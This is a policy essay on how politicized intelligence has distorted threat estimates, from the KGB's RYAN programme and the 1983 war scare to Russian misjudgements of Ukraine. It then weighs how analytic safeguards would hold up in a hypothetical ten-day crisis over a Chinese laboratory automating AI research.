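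Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said the orders distorted the reporting because officers had to send in alarming information even if they doubted it. Headquarters was alarmed by these reports and demanded more. Nobody had to falsify anything, because headquarters had asked for evidence on only one side of the question.

#### Scoring the balance of power

The KGB also had a computer model, which PFIAB described from secret sources. It combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. The model set American power at 100. The KGB believed the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The Politburo received monthly reports, though the board could not tell how much they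 influenced it.

Fischer found no evidence in the Stasi files that anyone had given the warning signs numerical weights. This may be compatible with the board's account, since the board was describing a measure of national power and the files mostly concern a checklist of events.

The model's worst flaw was its premise that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. This premise turned a measure of capability into a forecast of intention. A Chinese model with the same premise could use accurate figures for American chips and AI systems and still predict an attack just because the American lead had grown.

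#### How close was war in 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky recalled that Moscow sent urgent telegrams that week about an alert at American bases, implying that the countdown to an attack might have begun. American intelligence records described in Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* show that Soviet aircraft in East Germany carrying nuclear bombs went on 24-hour alert during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the heightened Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in reply, which PFIAB called fortunate but ill-informed.

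Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that no such crisis took place. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. The programme was still a research project, so Soviet leaders would hardly have based a nuclear strike on it. The link between RYAN and Able Archer rests on Gordievsky's memory, and Miles found no mention of the exercise in the memoirs of Soviet officials who would have been involved. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, he also argues that the alert in East Germany and Poland ended before the exercise began. That claim conflicts with the American records.

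There is stronger evidence that Soviet anxiety was real than that war was close. Soviet documents in the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. But an alert among air units does not show that the leadership expected an attack, and some leaders privately doubted one would come. In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use their missiles without sufficient reason.

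The board thought American analysts had also judged the episode badly. Two estimates in 1984 confidently dismissed the Soviet fears, though the analysts had little intelligence on what Soviet leaders believed. In the board's view, they should have set out the main possibilities, for instance that the fear was propaganda, a product of Kremlin power struggles, or sincere. They should then have given each a rough probability and described the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Taking an insincere fear seriously would have done little harm, but ignoring a sincere one could have led to provocative exercises and a greater risk of war.

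### Russian intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine

RYAN encouraged officers to exaggerate a threat. The Federal Security Service (FSB) made the opposite error before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when it assured officials that Ukraine's government would fall quickly. In the last days before the war, the FSB told its informants in Kyiv to leave the city but not to take their house keys, according to *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Miller and Belton.

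The FSB had spent decades spying on Ukraine, so it had access. Ukrainian and Western officials told the *Post* that its analysts either failed to foresee how hard Ukraine would fight or understood this but did not get the message through (quoted in Hot Air, *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed*, 2022). Those officials had reason to portray the FSB as incompetent, but Russian investigative journalists similarly found that the responsible department was known for "selling air" in place of reliable information (summarised in Novaya Gazeta Europe, *IStories*, 2022).

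Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, its head of foreign intelligence, Sergey Naryshkin, suggested to President Vladimir Putin on television giving the West one last chance to revive the Minsk peace agreements. Putin pressed him until he stammered his support for recognising two breakaway regions instead, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Failures of Russian Intelligence in the Ukraine War* (2023). Naryshkin was giving policy advice, not an estimate, but any analyst watching could see how Putin might respond to an unwelcome estimate.

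Punishment in the FSB also had little to do with being wrong. An expert interviewed by RFE/RL said that the Kremlin had punished colonels and generals for economic crimes, not for failing at their jobs, and that nobody would risk a career to tell the truth. The Conversation's *Ukraine war* says Sergey Beseda, who led the FSB's foreign branch, took the blame for the failure. But the Washington Post's *5 things you need to know about Russia's intelligence failures* reported the service's leaders had kept their posts.

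Subordinates who tell a leader what he wants to hear can make a rival look either stronger or weaker than it is. Chinese officials might exaggerate an American plan to dominate through AI, because their leaders already suspect one. Because the party has told Chinese laboratories to catch up, officials might also report that they have almost done so.

### Can closed systems judge a rival well?

Miles's research is also the best evidence here that analysts can read a rival correctly. Warsaw Pact observers had watched earlier versions of Able Archer, a NATO exercise, and correctly understood them as rehearsals. Many intelligence professionals were also sceptical of RYAN, the Soviet programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, called it a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American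 warning computers had mistaken geese for Soviet missiles, and he thought a Soviet system would deserve the same distrust.

Closed governments have some advantages. They can learn a great deal from an open rival's press and legislature, as well as from spies. Leaders who do not face competitive elections also have less need to use intelligence to win over the public, a pressure Rovner blames for much American politicization. Open debate also did not stop American agencies from being wrong about Iraq. Mattis argues that Chinese intelligence is neither amateurish nor strange. Its officers use familiar methods, and Chinese military scholars define intelligence much as Americans do, as knowledge that helps someone make a decision.

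But in such systems, the influence of good judgement depends heavily on whether the leader wants to hear it. Wolf doubted RYAN but still built an elaborate warning system for it because Moscow had ordered one. RYAN reports continued into 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved.

### What openness would correct

Suppose American agencies correctly judge China's best models to be eight months behind and see no sign that Beijing plans an attack. Chinese agencies might measure the same gap but conclude that Washington is about to use its lead to disarm China. The American estimate would be right about Chinese models and still leave the president unprepared for what China did next. American analysts therefore need to estimate what Beijing believes as well as how capable its models are.

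Openness about American AI would help most with facts that Chinese experts can check themselves. They can try models that are sold to the public, and published tests make it harder for a company or ministry in Beijing to make up an American breakthrough. Openness would help less with unreleased models, because Beijing would have to trust the American account of them.

Openness might not correct a mistaken view of American motives. The KGB and the Stasi had well-placed agents inside NATO's headquarters and knew its crisis procedures in detail. The procedures were designed to warn of a Soviet attack, but the two services decided that NATO could also use them to launch an attack of its own. PFIAB concluded that Soviet leaders could fundamentally misunderstand American motives "despite our open society". Similarly, People's Daily Online built its case from a published threat assessment, public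 hearings and an American journalist's investigation. Publishing evidence of a growing American lead could even increase the alarm, if Chinese leaders believe that a country far enough ahead will attack.

A rival may find conduct it can observe more convincing than statements. When planning Able Archer, the National Security Council kept several senior figures out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal. The KGB was already watching where American leaders went, so it could verify that they were absent.

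## How would each safeguard hold in an AI crisis, and what would strengthen it?

In a fictional scenario, the CIA hears on day one from a single secret source that a Chinese laboratory is three months from automating AI research. AI systems there would design and test their own successors with little human help. The president has publicly promised to act if China gets close, and advisers want a decision by day ten on whether to sabotage the laboratory's computers. Officials would have reason to take such a report seriously. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

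Most of the safeguards have worked too slowly in the past for a crisis this short:

| Safeguard | Earlier example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Formal estimate with dissents | Iraqi weapons, 2002 | About three weeks |
| Ombudsman's inquiry | 2020 election threats | More than two months |
| Second team | Team B's panel on Soviet objectives, 1976 | Twelve weeks |
| Second team | Bin Laden's compound, 2011 | A few days |
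| Congressional inquiry | Senate report on the Iraq estimate | 21 months after the estimate |
| Government test of a Chinese model | CAISI on GLM-5.2, 2026 | 22 days after the model's release |

Only the bin Laden review took less than ten days, and it used government analysts who could read the file at once.

### What the source's claim means

The ten-day deadline comes from the president's promise more than from the evidence. If the source is right about the three months, a decision on day 30 would still leave two months to act. But the source may have last seen the work weeks before the report reached Washington, so analysts should first find out when the three months began.

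A report should not be dismissed just because it comes from one person. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a secret model used only inside a laboratory is harder to monitor than one with outside customers. Spies, leaks and whistleblowers are among the few ways to learn about it. The Soviet defector Pasechnik and the source known as Curveball were each almost the only witness at first, but Pasechnik told the truth and Curveball lied.

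Analysts also need to establish what the source means by "automating AI research". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The source could mean that the Chinese laboratory will automate 26 percent of its research or all of it.

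Even full automation of AI research might not bring a sudden leap. Better AI systems would add to the research workforce, but new ideas would also become harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a number, *r*. After full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is 1 and accelerates if it is higher. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. On those figures, a laboratory three months from full automation would be up to 21 months from the tenfold pace. A chip shortage might prevent it from ever reaching that pace, though the evidence is mixed. An intelligence paper that judged only the source's honesty would omit these uncertainties about timing.

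### Written standards

The standards would help most in the first two days because analysts can follow them without new arrangements. Analysts would describe the source's access and motives, give the probability that the claim is true, and state their confidence in a separate sentence. ODNI's directive ICD 203 also says that considering alternatives is particularly important when an unlikely event could have a large effect. For example, the source might be repeating a manager's boast, or the laboratory might be automating routine engineering to cut costs. The second explanation would fit Brookings' argument that Chinese developers compete on more than raw capability.

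In an honest first paper, analysts might judge it unlikely that the laboratory will automate most of its research within three months, with low confidence because the judgment depends entirely on one person. But ICD 203 also lets agencies apply the standards to suit a paper's "production timeline". A manager in a hurry could cite that phrase to justify dropping the alternatives.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would write the standards into law, and a director could add to them but not contradict them. Most papers would also need a section explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives. The bill exempts papers of under 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief, the president's secret intelligence summary, from this second requirement. A warning about the laboratory would probably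 reach the president in that brief, so it would have to meet the standards but would not need the explanatory section.

The Iraq case suggests adding a line to the brief on how many independent sources support a judgement and when each last had access. However, the brief has little space, and a busy reader may learn to skip a line that appears every day.

The bill could also create a new way to pressure analysts. Agencies would have to measure compliance with the standards and use the results to evaluate individual performance. A manager could give a low score to an analyst with an unwelcome view, and it would be hard to prove the score unfair because even honest raters often disagree.

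### Testers whom the standards do not bind

On day four the White House might ask CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, whether the laboratory's newest public model supports the source's claim. CAISI's testers could not examine the secret system, but they might find that the public model had become much better at writing research code. They could call this "consistent with" rapid automation without saying how likely automation was or what else might explain the result. The president might well find the Commerce Department's paper, which expressed no doubts, more persuasive than the CIA's heavily qualified one, even though the CIA had stronger evidence.

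ICD 203 would not apply to the Commerce paper, and neither would its companion rule on citing sources, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which covers the same agencies. The Senate bill would not close this gap, because it covers only products that "an element of the intelligence community" publishes. The bill would also set up an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department to advise the secretary and bring intelligence to the department's staff. Commerce officials could then draw on more secret information in their own papers, but they would still have no analytic standards to follow.

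The president could close the gap by making CAISI part of the intelligence community, so that ICD 203 would apply in full. But American AI companies might share less with an intelligence agency, and CAISI might never resume publishing its results.

A narrower law would do less damage. It could require any government body that assesses foreign AI for a national security decision to describe its evidence, state its uncertainty, consider other explanations and explain any change from its earlier work. This proposal is an inference from the gap, but it has some expert support. AIPIO's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) reports that participants agreed that the ideas behind ICD 203 apply in both the public and private sectors, although working methods differ.

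CAISI's testers could reasonably object that a test score is a measurement and needs no probability. The law should therefore apply to testers only when they go beyond the score to say what a lab can do in secret or will do next. Testers would also need someone to hear their complaints, since the ombudsman under ICD 203 serves intelligence analysts. The law would not cover a White House aide who summarised the CIA and CAISI papers for the president.

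### Recorded dissent

Agencies could record their disagreements well before day ten. ICD 203 requires analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention, and a dissent can be a single paragraph. Access to the evidence is a harder problem, because the CIA might show the original report to only a few people to protect the source, and an agency that has not read it cannot say much about it. Agencies without AI specialists might also join the majority by default, much as two collection agencies did over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

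The bin Laden case suggests a better procedure. Each agency would write down its own probability before seeing the others', and the president would receive all the figures, with the reasons for the highest and lowest. The written estimate would also list which agencies had relevant technical knowledge, instead of reporting what "most agencies" thought.

A president who had promised to act could still choose the highest figure, as presidents can now, but a written range would at least show that they had. A greater worry is that similar figures from five agencies could be mistaken for five separate pieces of evidence when all five had read the same report, so the paper would have to note the shared source.

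### The ombudsman

An analyst told on day four to change "unlikely" to "likely" would probably not have a ruling from an ombudsman by day ten. Under ICD 203, analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's complaint procedures, unless they think those would not keep the complaint confidential. The ODNI ombudsman reports to the deputy director who also oversees how agencies apply the standards. Zulauf (2021), in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, notes that agencies can pressure analysts through assignments, travel and performance reviews. During his 2020 election inquiry, Zulauf consulted lawyers and former ombudsmen before continuing.

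The simplest way to capture the ombudsman's office is to leave it empty or fill it with a loyalist. ICD 203 requires the ombudsman to be a senior executive with no other ODNI post, but a director can change that rule. A fixed term would complement Curlee's proposals for direct access to Congress and written notice of any removal. Congress already has a model in the Senate bill, which would give a three-year term to the head of the proposed counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department.

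These changes would make the ombudsman more independent but not much faster. A fixed term would also protect a bad ombudsman, and a direct line to Congress could turn an ordinary editing dispute into a partisan fight. To help by day ten, the ombudsman would need the power to attach a short note to a paper saying that an analyst has challenged a particular judgement and that the complaint is unresolved. No such power exists, and it would let any analyst who lost an argument cast doubt on a correct warning. Requiring the ombudsman to review the drafts first would reduce that risk, because the ombudsman can often see within an hour that a judgement was changed without new evidence.

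An analyst could also go to Congress as a whistleblower. The Senate bill would give inspectors general seven days to tell a whistleblower how to contact the intelligence committees securely, so someone who came forward on day four of a crisis might wait until day eleven. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the committee rejected stronger whistleblower protections nine to eight, along party lines. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who sponsored the protections, wrote that some whistleblowers fear retaliation if the directors see the details of their complaints.

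The House version of the bill would instead give the intelligence community's inspector general the same law enforcement powers that inspectors general in cabinet departments have, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The inspector general, Christopher Fox, argues that these powers would help preserve evidence and protect whistleblowers. The powers might deter a manager from deleting a draft, but a criminal investigation would not finish in ten days. A partisan inspector general could also use them to frighten analysts.

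### A second team

If its members already had clearances, a second team could do more by day ten than any other safeguard. They would read the source's file, estimate how likely the claim was, and list the evidence they would expect to see if the claim were true, such as a jump in the laboratory's electricity use.

The team would need good records to check such signs quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government AI project devote significant intelligence resources to assessing Chinese progress. Its staff could follow data centres' energy use through grid data, track smuggled chips and keep lists of the most important laboratories and researchers. With these records, a second team might check the source's story in a day or two, instead of spending most of the ten days gathering data.

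Few people with clearances know how AI research works in practice. The Senate bill would send two employees from each of five intelligence agencies to technology companies for a year, and they would then owe their agencies two years of service. That would produce up to ten people a year with both a clearance and this knowledge, though some might return sharing the companies' views or hoping to work for them. The House bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, but that official would mainly advise the director and help agencies adopt AI.

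The easiest way to control a review is to choose its members. A president could turn to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose presidential appointees prompted the CIA's 2026 retractions. The Rumsfeld Commission suggests an alternative, in which the leaders of both parties in Congress would name a standing roster of reviewers, who would get security clearances in advance. The director would have to call on a few of them within a day of any warning that might lead to drastic action.

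A roster chosen by both parties would protect against partisan bias, but not against a belief both parties share. In 2026 many Democrats and Republicans agreed that China was a dangerous rival in AI, so both parties might choose people inclined to believe the source. The roster should include some members who have publicly argued that Chinese progress is exaggerated.

### Congress

Congress could ask good questions by day ten, but it probably could not stop the president. US law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. The administration would prepare their briefing, and they could not discuss it in public or show it to an expert.

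Members of Congress would also have little to compare the source's claim with. ODNI's public 2026 threat assessment called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That phrase would not help anyone judge whether one laboratory was three months from a breakthrough. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a report on Chinese AI every six months. This would at least show members whether the claim departed suddenly from the trend, although parts of the report would be months old.

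Congress can also write its own assessment. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report on Chinese models has a classified annex, so committee staff evidently saw classified material. But two Republican chairmen issued the report, and it combines findings about China with policies they wanted. In a crisis, Democrats might ignore a similar report, and Republicans might ignore one from a committee led by Democrats after January 2027.

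Older proposals would strengthen the committees. The R Street Institute (2018) wanted members of the House intelligence committee to have their own designated staff and Congress to get better at working with whistleblowers. CNAS (2019) suggested giving the majority party only one more seat than the minority on that committee, but admitted that the House was unlikely to agree soon. Neither change would give members more time. Judging by the Pentagon's one-sided Iraq briefings in 2002, it would help more to require that leaders of both parties receive the full estimate, its dissents and the second team's reply at the same time as the president. The administration would object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that a leak could kill the source.

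Congress has more influence over decisions that can wait. The Senate bill would require the director of national intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it. In the ten-day scenario, if the source was right, the laboratory would finish its work before those 90 days were up.

### Outside experts

The people who know most about automated AI research work for the companies trying to achieve it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the leading laboratories are best placed to measure it, because they keep the most informative data secret. By day ten, a few of their engineers could tell analysts whether the source's account made technical sense and what a laboratory usually has to get working first.

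But their employers might gain from an answer that made China seem close. Chan and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and when Stanford broadcast a discussion of the US–China race, its guests were the heads of national security policy at OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). They could still be right, but a president who heard only from them would be relying on people whose employers have a stake in the answer.

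Think-tank experts can have strong commitments too. *Red Lines* was written by a researcher who argued in August that the United States should "go on offense against China's AI developers" (CNAS, 2026). That view is legitimate, but it matters if the same researcher is asked whether the evidence justifies sabotage.

The Senate bill screens outsiders for only some of these interests. It would bar ODNI from using its main account to support joint analytic work with any think tank that takes money from a foreign government, with exceptions for some governments. It has no similar rule about money from AI companies.

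Excluding everyone with a stake in the estimate would leave mostly people who had never run a large AI experiment. It would be better for experts to declare their income, shareholdings and policy positions before they see the evidence, and for analysts to consult experts whose interests oppose one another. Officials could still use a declared interest to dismiss a correct answer, much as the Air Force pointed to the Army's and Navy's interests to dismiss their estimates of Soviet missiles.

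Clearances are the other bottleneck. The Senate committee favours faster clearances or "one-time read-ins", meaning access to a single secret matter, for leading AI companies and researchers. Its aim is to counter foreign threats to American AI, but the same arrangement could let outside experts review an estimate. The committee is also wary of shortcuts, since it wants a yearly count of people given access outside the usual vetting rules. Quick access makes it easier for a spy to get in, and it lets an administration admit only the experts it expects to agree.

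#### Methods that outsiders can repeat

Analysts can get some help from uncleared researchers without revealing secrets. They could ask how long a laboratory with a given number of chips would need to go from automating a quarter of its research to automating most of it. The researchers could publish their reasoning for others to check, and only the analysts would know why the question mattered.

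*Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues for a similar division of labour in monitoring AI. Outsiders would collect and combine public signs, which no single institution could follow, while governments added secret intelligence. If only intelligence agencies did the monitoring, the public could not hold them to account. But a Chinese laboratory could read the published methods and learn what to hide, so analysts would have to keep some indicators secret, and outsiders could not check those.

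### Fixing indicators and thresholds in advance

Even if everyone believed the source, officials might disagree about whether the laboratory was dangerous. The United States has no agreed level of AI capability at which a rival's project justifies sabotage. On day five, each adviser could define danger in a way that supported the decision they already wanted.

*Red Lines* argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. A threshold based on capability would depend less on the disputed capability lag. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk, which makes clear red lines even harder to draw.

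The forecasting study lists signs of how far a laboratory has automated its research, including the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code they write, their error rates and the kinds of problem people delegate to them. American companies could report these figures. A spy might supply a few of them for a Chinese laboratory, but analysts would have to rely mostly on evidence about its electricity use, chips and hiring.

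Since no single sign is reliable, officials could agree before a crisis on how much evidence each kind of action needs. The steps below are an illustration, not a published proposal:

| Evidence about the laboratory | What it could justify |
|---|---|
| One source without corroboration | More spying, and tighter security at American laboratories |
| A second independent source, or a physical sign such as a jump in power use | Preparing an operation and briefing leaders of both parties |
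| Both of these, and a probability above an agreed figure from the analysts and the second team | A presidential decision on sabotage |

In the scenario, the president would still be on the first row on day one. Agreeing on the steps early would make them harder to manipulate, just as choosing tests in advance makes CAISI's results harder to manipulate. Relatedly, Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

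Thresholds can go out of date quickly. If officials had decided in March 2026 that a laboratory was alarming once AI did a quarter of its research unaided, Anthropic would have crossed that threshold by August. Someone would have to review the thresholds every few months, and each review would be another opportunity for political pressure. A rival that learned the thresholds might also stay just below them. For both reasons, the steps should limit what weak evidence can justify but never oblige a president to attack.

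#### Keeping score

The president would also want to know how often the analysts had been right about Chinese AI before. Analysts could adapt Team B's idea of an annex on past judgements by recording monthly numerical forecasts of events that anyone can later confirm, such as whether a Chinese model will pass a given test by a given date. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says there is evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress. A year of scored forecasts would be enough to show whether the agencies usually overestimated it too, or underestimated it.

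Both versions of the intelligence bill would restrict how intelligence staff use secret information in prediction markets. But both allow authorised intelligence activities, so neither would stop an agency from keeping an internal record.

As with the Canadian forecasts, a good score would not prove that analysts could judge a secret laboratory. Analysts might also choose easy forecasts to protect their scores, and a director could fire someone over a few unlucky misses. An independent office could reduce both problems by setting the questions and publishing scores for teams instead of individuals.

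### The case against more procedure

Analysts do not have the right to make the decision. Voters can remove a president but not a CIA analyst, and a president may reasonably act on a warning that is probably wrong if ignoring it could be disastrous. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who once reviewed the President's Daily Brief, distinguishes informing from deciding in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. He criticises the CIA's 2026 retractions but accepts that policymakers can dismiss what analysts write.

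Safeguards should therefore protect the estimate and leave the decision to the president. On day ten, the president could order the sabotage even though the agencies called the breakthrough unlikely, but should not then claim they had called it certain. Congress could later ask whether the decision was wise. Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat, wants that kind of review of the 2026 war with Iran. In views printed with the Senate committee's report, he writes that senior officials apparently discounted American assessments that were less optimistic than Israel's.

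A second objection is that checking takes time, so a true warning may arrive too late to use. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the check can find and how soon the danger will arrive. Suppose the source has a 40 percent chance of being right, and missing a real breakthrough would be twice as bad as a wrongful attack. Suppose also that ten more days of checking would expose half of all false alarms and never reject a true one. Waiting would then be better unless the laboratory, if the warning were true, had more than about a 38 percent chance of finishing during those ten days. That is unlikely for a laboratory three months from finishing but possible for one two weeks away.

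The result changes if the check can wrongly dismiss a true warning. American analysts explained away the Bitterfeld calcium in 1947. Another review by people who held the same theory about uranium ore would have made them more confident but no more accurate.

The checks could overlap, however. Analysts could send a first paper on day two, and the second team could start on day three. The agencies could submit their separate probabilities by day six, and the two teams could answer each other by day eight. If a check was late, the warning would go to the president anyway, marked as unreviewed, so nobody could block it by asking for one more review. An official who wanted a quick strike might still try to keep the file from the second team until the deadline passed. The warning should therefore include a note naming whoever delayed the review.
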